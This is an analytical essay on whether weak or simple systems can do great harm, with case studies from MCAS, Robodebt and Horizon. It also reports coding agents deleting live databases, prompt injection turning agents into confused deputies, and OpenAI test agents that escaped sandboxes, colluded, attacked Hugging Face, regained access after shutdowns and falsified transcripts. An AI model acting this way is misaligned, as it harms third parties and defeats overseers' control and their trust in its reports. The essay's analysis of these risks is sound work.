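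Restricting a program's rights helps less when its job requires broad ones. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had the right to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a trusted program that is induced to use its rights for someone who lacks them.

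Prompt injection turns an AI agent into a confused deputy. The sender of an email can't open the recipient's files, but may be able to trick an agent that reads the email into opening them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one apparent remedy, giving a model extensive access to a user's personal information so it can better judge the user's intentions, conflicts with the principle of least privilege. Attackers could then trick the model into revealing that information.

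### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was ordinary flight-control software, not AI. The 737 MAX had a greater tendency to pitch up than earlier 737s, and Boeing added MCAS so that the plane would feel the same to pilots. When the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

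The two crashes that followed unfolded like this:

1. On 28 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a reading 21 degrees off. MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. Boeing hadn't told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed, so the crew didn't understand what was happening. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, seems to have been crucial in helping them, as the Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported. They cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely.
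2. The plane's log didn't mention the continuous stall warning or the emergency checklist that the crew had used. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* includes this among the contributing factors that Indonesian investigators identified.
3. The next morning, the same plane took off with the same fault. The captain corrected the nose-down movement more than 20 times, but MCAS kept starting again. The plane hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.
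4. On 10 March 2019, a bad reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. This crew also cut the power to the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS acted again. All 157 people on board died.

Boeing's safety case depended on pilots stepping in. Following official guidance, Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, Fortune (2020) reported.

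*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigative report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames Boeing's secrecy and weak FAA oversight as well as the software. Those findings explain how MCAS came to have so much control over the plane and why nobody removed that control in time. But the program itself only compared a number with a threshold, and one failure killed 189 people. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system's capability limits the harm a single failure can cause.

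The repair to MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, mostly limited its control over the aircraft. The FAA required MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors, and Boeing also changed it to act only once per event and never with more force than pilots could overcome.

### A coding agent and a missing file

The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database in February 2026 while he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of everything it manages. The timeline that Grigorev published on alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, shows how a missing state file led to the deletion:

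1. Grigorev put a new website in the same Terraform setup as an existing platform for online courses. Claude recommended keeping them separate, but sharing saved perhaps $5–10 a month.
2. He had just changed computers and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing platform as if it didn't exist and began creating duplicates. He noticed and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file from his other computer.
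4. The agent unpacked the archive and put the old state file in place of the new one. Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's list now contained the live platform.
5. The agent proposed a cleaner method, which was to have Terraform delete everything it managed. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

The command deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

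Claude Code isn't a weak system in the strict sense, since it can plan and adapt, but the deletion required neither ability. A one-line script running the same command with the same state file would have destroyed just as much. Grigorev blamed himself. He now reviews every plan, runs the commands himself, and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

Two other deletions are similar. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told the owner that nobody could reverse the deletion, but Replit's ordinary undo function reversed it. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's live data and the backups stored with it. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed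 Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this took a single request and nine seconds. Crane spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings while customers arrived to collect cars. The PocketOS agent had searched for a password-like token that nobody had given it for the task, so its capability did contribute to the harm.

The hosting company, Railway, later recovered PocketOS's data. It also changed its system so that deletions requested by software take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions made through its website already did, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The delay gives people two days to notice an agent's mistake, though it doesn't make the agent less likely to make one.

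### The same mistakes with different permissions

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, studied how much an agent's surroundings affect the harm its mistakes cause. In one part of the study, a script instead of an AI made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a whole table, in four kinds of database with different permissions and backups. With the minimum backups that the vendors' documentation describes, every loss of protected data could be reversed.

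In the other part, six small AI models did routine chores that contained traps, such as clearing out test data when real data was close by. With default settings, the share of trials with a permanent loss ranged from zero on one database, which saves a copy before it empties or removes a table, to 15% on two others. The share varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%, so the study doesn't show that access matters more than the model. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a spare copy of a table.

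Least privilege prevented the loss of original data on two databases but made almost no difference on four. On those four, between a third and a little over half of the losses occurred because the agent obeyed an instruction that the researchers had planted in a customer-support note. The agent was a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority, because its ordinary work required the right to delete rows. In 24 of 4,032 trials with reduced permissions, an agent also used an administrator's login that it had found in a table. Kaya and colleagues develop a database tool, and they added several of these analyses after seeing the first results, so other researchers should repeat the work.

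### False alarms about nuclear attack

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the US Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. According to a report that October by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, officers called NORAD, the command responsible for missile warning, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while screens at the Pentagon showed something different. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off in Hawaii. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the officers called off the alert.

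The cause was a failed computer chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in a device that sent NORAD's warnings to the other command posts. To check that the lines worked, the device constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

The chip's failure resembles the case of the random number generator wired to a missile, except that the chip had no connection to a launch system. It could only alarm people, who had a few minutes to check the warning against separate evidence. The same protections worked in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live system and appeared as a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because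 he expected a real attack to involve many more.

These cases show that people can stop a simple fault from becoming a disaster, but not how reliably they do so, because few investigators would have survived to document a false alarm that started a nuclear war.

### Limits on context, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix and colleagues turns this reasoning into advice for governments and companies. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI escape human control, and at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend acting on three things outside the system:

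- **Deployment context** is the combination of a task and a place. A system that scans old military archives poses less danger than one that helps choose targets, even if both belong to the same army. Organisations should work out how a malfunction could spread to connected systems.
- **Affordances** should each be necessary for the task, and organisations should consider every action they make possible.
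- **Permissions** should cover only what the task needs, and organisations should weigh the convenience of letting a system act alone against the loss of oversight.

They would refuse to give an AI direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits.

The advice is for advanced AI, but it suits simpler systems just as well. MCAS could lower the plane's nose repeatedly when it needed to do so only once, and Grigorev's agent could delete the database when it needed only to remove some duplicates.

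Stix and colleagues put the Replit deletion in their mildest category, "deviation", for events that do limited harm and are easy to contain. The other two deletions probably belong there too. So far, the coding-agent cases are much weaker evidence of great harm than MCAS is. They show that a failure can destroy everything the agent can access, but in each case that was one small organisation's data.

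### Whether systems have to earn their access

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations already protect themselves, because a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings long before it gets to make consequential decisions. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally and broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never be in charge of anything important.

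This argument responds to the fear that a powerful AI would follow orders too literally. It is stronger for weak systems, because they can't fake good behavior during a trial to win more access. If the argument is right, weak systems will seldom do great harm because people will seldom trust them with dangerous things. Releasing AI step by step could then be fairly safe, even though capability sets no limit on harm.

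There is some evidence that people give AI systems more freedom only gradually. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could extend their trials only as far as safety allowed. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. People also seem to extend trust to coding agents gradually. A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they hadn't stopped watching. Fewer than 1% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer service looked irreversible.

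Trusting a system in stages works when the minor tasks resemble the important ones and when small failures are common enough to see and mild enough to survive. MCAS met neither condition. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash, and MCAS was harmless as long as the sensor worked. Engineers had to simulate a bad sensor to learn how MCAS would behave with one, and Boeing had not examined what repeated false activations would do. Petrov's satellites had a similar weakness, since the sunlight that triggered their false alarm required an unusual alignment.

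A good record can also become a poor guide when a system or its operating conditions change. Boeing's original version of MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time and required a second kind of sensor to confirm a sharp manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the requirement for a second kind of sensor and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The safety analysis it had given the FAA still listed the limit as 0.6, according to a 2019 investigation by *The Seattle Times*. In Grigorev's case, the change was a new computer, and in 1979 it was exercise data in a live system. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a hospital program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

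Often, though, nobody grants access in stages, and an organisation can't do so if it doesn't know what access it has granted. PocketOS had created its token to manage web addresses and didn't know that the token could also delete data. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required. Kaya and colleagues found that following database vendors' own introductory instructions gave the agent administrator rights on most of the databases in their study, and that some required no login.

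Commercial pressure has the same effect on a larger scale. The House investigation found that competition with a new Airbus model led Boeing to cut costs and protect its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage such haste because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. That is most plausible when whoever grants the access also bears the loss, as Grigorev did, but PocketOS's customers and Boeing's passengers had no say in the access that hurt them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies need regulation when they can pass the costs of poor safety to others. But the 737 MAX had a regulator, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that its certification had complied with the rules.

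## Simple decision systems with official authority

A program that cannot control an aircraft or delete a database may still do serious harm if officials act on its output. Benefit agencies can stop payments and seize wages, and courts can send people to prison. When an institution treats a program's calculation as fact, the institution's authority adds to the power the program has been given, just as technical permissions do.

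Four conditions can turn a crude calculation into serious harm:

- Officials presume that the output is correct.
- The burden of proof shifts, so the person affected has to show that the output is wrong.
- Penalties and collection follow automatically.
- Appeals are slow, or the deadline passes before the person hears of the decision.

Suppose a program wrongly accuses 10,000 people. If officials have to find evidence before they act, and therefore drop 95% of the false accusations, 500 people suffer. If the accused have to disprove the accusation instead, and only 30% manage it, 7,000 suffer, even though the program is equally inaccurate in both cases.

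### Robodebt and averaged income

The Australian government scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records the scheme used gave only annual earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to show that the report had been honest, and it demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

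A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their annual earnings are A$26,000, so the program assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200.

| Fortnights | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
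|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | Not checked |
| 14–26 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$200 |

The program concludes that the person received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200. The true debt is zero.

Averaging gets the year's total earnings right. It understates the first half by A$13,000 and overstates the second half by the same amount. But the two errors don't cancel, because the person claimed nothing in the first half and there is no benefit to adjust there. If $B(y)$ is the benefit due on fortnightly earnings of $y$, $\bar{y}$ is the average, and $C$ is the set of fortnights in which the person claimed, the false debt for someone who reported honestly is

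$$D = \sum_{j \in C}\left[B(y_j) - B(\bar{y})\right]$$

The error is zero if earnings never vary. When they do vary, it is usually positive, because people tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least. The scheme's errors therefore mostly affected people with irregular work and mostly favoured the government.

People could disprove such a debt with old payslips, but the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, and many no longer had them. If people did not pay, the government used debt collectors or took the money from their tax refunds, according to Services Australia (2025), the agency that now pays benefits.

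The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The average was a little over A$4,000 per person. The scheme recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

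In July 2023, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission found that averaging broke the law on how to calculate income, often gave wrong results, and had been flawed from the start.

The government took about four years to correct the scheme. The public was criticising the averaging by the end of 2016, and the government paused the scheme in January 2017. That April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. It ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

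Compensation took longer still. Victims received about A$112 million in 2022 from a first settlement, then appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reports that the new settlement comes to A$548.5 million with legal and other costs.

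### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

In the US state of Michigan, the Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged wages in much the same way and also automated the accusation of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, made these findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in a lawsuit by claimants, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed decision rules:

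1. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. It could spread a quarter's wages evenly over every week, so someone who worked for a month and then claimed benefits seemed to have been earning while claiming.
2. A discrepancy triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose.
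3. Failing to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, produced the same finding.
4. MiDAS sent a demand for the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value.
5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS moved to intercept tax refunds. The agency could then take the rest from the claimant's wages.

Failing to answer an agency's questions is weak evidence of fraud. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of its emails, because she had stopped claiming benefits in 2013 and saw no reason to read them.

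According to the claimants' complaint, as summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), an early review of 22,427 automated findings concluded that over 93% did not involve fraud. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives somewhat lower final figures. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone and 44% of another 22,589 in which staff took part, about 44,000 in total.

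The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS had no way of assessing intent, yet it accused people of intentional fraud. In other cases, there may have been no overpayment. Partway through the review of the cases that staff had handled, 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

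Appeals corrected few of the errors. The state had resolved 4,955 of the fraud findings from this period through appeals. It later reviewed another 62,784 that people had not appealed. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit that FOX 17 (2016) reported.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off the automatic findings after 22 months, but its review of old cases, which covered nearly 50,000 people, took until August 2017. By then it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants received final approval in January 2024, over ten years after MiDAS started (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

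### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting program supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, used it to record sales and cash. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually expected the sub-postmaster to cover it.

Some of the shortfalls were false. In one fault that came to light in 2015, a sub-postmaster in Scotland entered an £8,000 cash transfer and the screen seemed to freeze. The sub-postmaster pressed a key repeatedly, and the system recorded the transfer four times, which left the accounts wrong by £24,000.

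English law made such errors hard to contest. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule as Horizon was reaching the branches. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless the defence produced some evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided it, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

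The presumption also involves a mistake about probability. Suppose a bug creates a false shortfall in one monthly account in 1,000, and theft creates a real one equally often. The program is right about 99.9% of accounts, but prosecutions arise only from accounts that show a shortfall, and half of those are wrong. A court therefore needs to know how likely it is that a bug, rather than theft, caused the shortfall.

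Nobody has established how often Horizon produced false shortfalls. Even a tiny rate would matter, since 11,500 branches balancing their books monthly for 15 years would produce about 2 million accounts. More than 900 people were convicted on evidence from Horizon, and about 10,000 are eligible for redress.

In December 2019, 20 years after Horizon was introduced, the High Court ruled that its original version was "not remotely robust". Parliament did not quash most of the convictions until May 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

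### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checked their claims later. From 2013, a statistical model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores without knowing why the scores were high. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority dropped that factor in 2018, and the data protection regulator ruled in 2020 that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

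A high score only led to a check. The worst harm came afterwards, when the authority often reclaimed the entire year's benefit if even a small part of a family's costs was undocumented. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove a €500 payment could owe the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

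A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Nearly 70,000 parents later applied for redress, and the state had recognised more than 40,000 as victims by 2025. The model's error rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because many victims came to the authority's attention in other ways. For example, its fraud teams often suspected every parent who used a particular childcare agency.

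### Child benefit and missing return journeys

Officials were still making similar mistakes in 2025. HMRC, the UK tax authority, used travel records to predict which parents had moved abroad and so could no longer claim child benefit. It stopped payments to about 23,500 families because the records showed a parent leaving the country but not coming back, and asked them for proof that they still lived in Britain.

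Many returns were missing from the travel records. Some parents in Northern Ireland had flown out from Belfast and come home through Dublin, and others had booked flights they never took. In a trial, HMRC had compared the travel records with payroll data, which could show that someone still had a job in the UK, but it dropped that check when it expanded the scheme. Most of the families turned out to be eligible. After press reports in October, HMRC apologised and restored the payroll check. It corrected the problem in months rather than years, partly because families noticed at once when their payments stopped, whereas many people in Michigan did not know that the state had accused them of anything.

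### Whether officials did the harm

Each of these programs either worked roughly as designed or had faults that people refused to admit. One could therefore argue that officials caused the harm and the software was only their tool.

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, the social services department had advised that income averaging was unlawful, but the proposal that went to a cabinet committee mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the department while the proposal was being prepared, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

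In Michigan, the agency wrote the rules that MiDAS followed. Its consultants had recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions, but they had also proposed averaging wages and complained that staff were too reluctant to find fraud. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody listened, according to a later ruling in the case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. In Britain, the Williams inquiry concluded that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

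The argument about capability concerns failures that the people in charge would have prevented. Horizon's accounting faults were of that kind, at least at first. Robodebt's averaging was deliberate, and some of the people responsible knew of the objections to it, so much of the harm was closer to misuse. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that a very simple program can do great harm when a government enforces its results, but weaker evidence about harm from accidents.

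The software still changed what the officials could do, mostly by increasing the number of cases they could pursue. Before Robodebt, the Australian department investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and its staff often asked employers for pay records. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week. Officials could have averaged incomes by hand, and sometimes had, but they could not have done so for hundreds of thousands of people while also checking each case.

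Automation also made decisions much faster than anyone could correct them. One Michigan claimant's file shows that the system moved her case from pending to closed within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If she had known to appeal, she would have had to wait for a human judge.

The evidence on uniformity is more mixed. A program applies a bad rule to everyone, whereas some examiners will hesitate, and the consultants' complaint suggests that Michigan's did. The reversal rate was also about half as high when staff took part, but they may have handled different kinds of cases, and 44% is still a very high error rate. Staff were supposed to follow the same decision rules as the computer. A rigid rule can cause much of the harm even when people apply it, and adding a person helps little if that person isn't free to disagree.

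The appearance of neutrality is harder to measure, but it mattered most with Horizon. A manager who accused hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft on a hunch would have had to explain it, but a printed balance seemed to need no explanation and didn't seem to come from a person who might be mistaken or biased.

Automation also let officials carry out parts of a punishment without judging the case. The head of collections in Michigan testified that she had no part in fraud findings and no power to stop collection. When people phoned her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call another number. The staff who prepared files used to oppose claimants in bankruptcy did not check whether the fraud findings were valid.

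It was also difficult to hold officials responsible afterwards. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of two Michigan supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission warned that more sophisticated systems could do even greater harm, partly because people would find them harder to understand. Robodebt was simple enough that victims who still had their payslips could refute its income averaging with basic arithmetic.

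## What capability does limit

The best reason to think that weak systems are safer is that they do not search for harmful actions, hide their faults, adapt to defences or work around a shutdown, so people can usually stop and repair them. Officials defended Australia's Robodebt scheme for years, but the software did nothing to stay in use when the government ended it.

### How steering makes rare harms likely

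*Steering* means choosing actions because they lead to an outcome, and changing them when something blocks the way. Suppose one of the million actions a system can take is disastrous. If the system errs once in 100 uses, and each error is an action picked at random, it takes the disastrous one about once in 100 million uses.

Now suppose the disastrous action also yields something a second system is looking for, such as a password it needs to finish a task. If this system tries the actions one after another, it finds the password within a million tries. If each try lets it rule out half of the remaining actions, it needs only about 20, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Either way, the system causes the disaster as a side effect of getting the password.

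The difference is even greater when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires five correct choices in a row, each from 100 options. Random choices get all five right once in $100^5$ (10 billion) attempts on average. A system that steers by checking after each choice whether it has made progress needs at most $5 \times 100 = 500$ tries. If a safeguard adds a sixth choice of the same kind, the random disaster becomes 100 times rarer, but the steering system needs at most 100 more tries. Layers of safeguards therefore protect much better against random faults than against a system that steers, unless they also keep it from learning which attempts got it closer.

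OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a nearly direct comparison between an internal model and earlier ones. OpenAI entered the internal model in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a post on a public website. Its *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a way around the block. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

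The example supports the same-position reading, that a strong system's worst failure would be worse than a weak one's if both had the same access. The harm was trivial, though. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the model's technique and used it in their own entries.

The steering argument applies to harms that are rare among a system's possible errors. It doesn't rule out disaster when one error is enough to cause it, as it was when MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, received a bad sensor reading. Heavy use can also make a disaster likely when its chance per use is one in 100 million.

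### A weaker claim

The argument supports a more modest claim than the one that step-by-step release relies on:

1. A weak system does not pursue harm, or anything that harm would help it get.
2. It does not conceal its faults.
3. It does not adapt when people block it or switch it off.
4. People who notice a failure can therefore stop it and repair the system.
5. So low capability limits how far a system pursues harm and defends it against correction, but not how large an accident can be.

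The first three premises follow almost directly from the definition of a weak system. The fourth is a prediction about people, and it depends on how long they take. If a failure does harm at a steady rate $h$, the total is

$$H = h\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

where the three times are how long people take to notice the failure, decide to act and bring it to an end. A weak system can't lengthen any of these on purpose. But any of them can be long for other reasons.

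People can miss a fault even if nothing is hiding it, although a strong system might hide one more thoroughly. When FirstEnergy's alarm program broke, the operators took its silence to mean that the grid was healthy. A false shortfall in the Horizon accounts looked just like theft, and users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

A program can also defeat people's first attempts to stop it just by repeating the same action. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down again each time the pilots corrected it, and many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed in July 2024 crashed again each time they restarted. Once engineers find a fix that works, though, a weak system won't adapt to get around it.

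That advantage doesn't help if the harm is complete before anyone can respond. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data took nine seconds. During the false nuclear alarms, officers had a few minutes to check the warnings, but a system that launched missiles automatically would have given them no time to do so.

Institutions can also keep a faulty system running. The Post Office, not the software, resisted correction of Horizon for about 20 years, using lawyers and prosecutions. Nearly all of the delay was in $t_{\text{decide}}$, which the software's weakness did not shorten. Sienicki and Sienicki propose treating danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them, though they admit that nobody has a common scale for measuring the two. The comparison still explains how a program as simple as Horizon could be out of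 control. The sub-postmasters had almost no means of checking it, and those who could have checked it chose to trust it.

The weaker claim is therefore true, though limited. When the people in charge decide to stop a weak system, it stays stopped. This is an advantage, and events in 2026 showed what happens when people lose it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that the company had never meant to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure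 their maximum capability.

Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They found an internal service that let them leave one another messages and reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but expected it to help the group.

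The agents were trying to get a better test result. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its timeline of the attack, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

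OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator-level access to a larger cluster. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. In updates to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents used accounts on four other services.

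The known damage was much smaller than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. She quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud systems only as a simulation.

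The two companies took very different amounts of time to respond:

- **Hugging Face** cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers, and told the public on 16 July.
- **OpenAI** began the investigation that exposed the agents after an alert on 19 July. It connected them to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to respond. In late May, staff saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

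The events of early July show most clearly how a system that steers differs from a simple fault. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service. It shut the service down, closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and another to reach the internet, whereas a worm can't invent a new route when engineers block the one it uses.

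Some agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all of them small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In these cases the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but such deception could also mislead investigators, who use the same transcripts.

Some attempts to stop the agents worked. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI ended the tests once it understood what was happening. But by then, agents running on a different internal model had found keys left behind by an earlier group that had been stopped, and had used those keys to regain administrator access to OpenAI's service.

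### Breaches in Anthropic's tests

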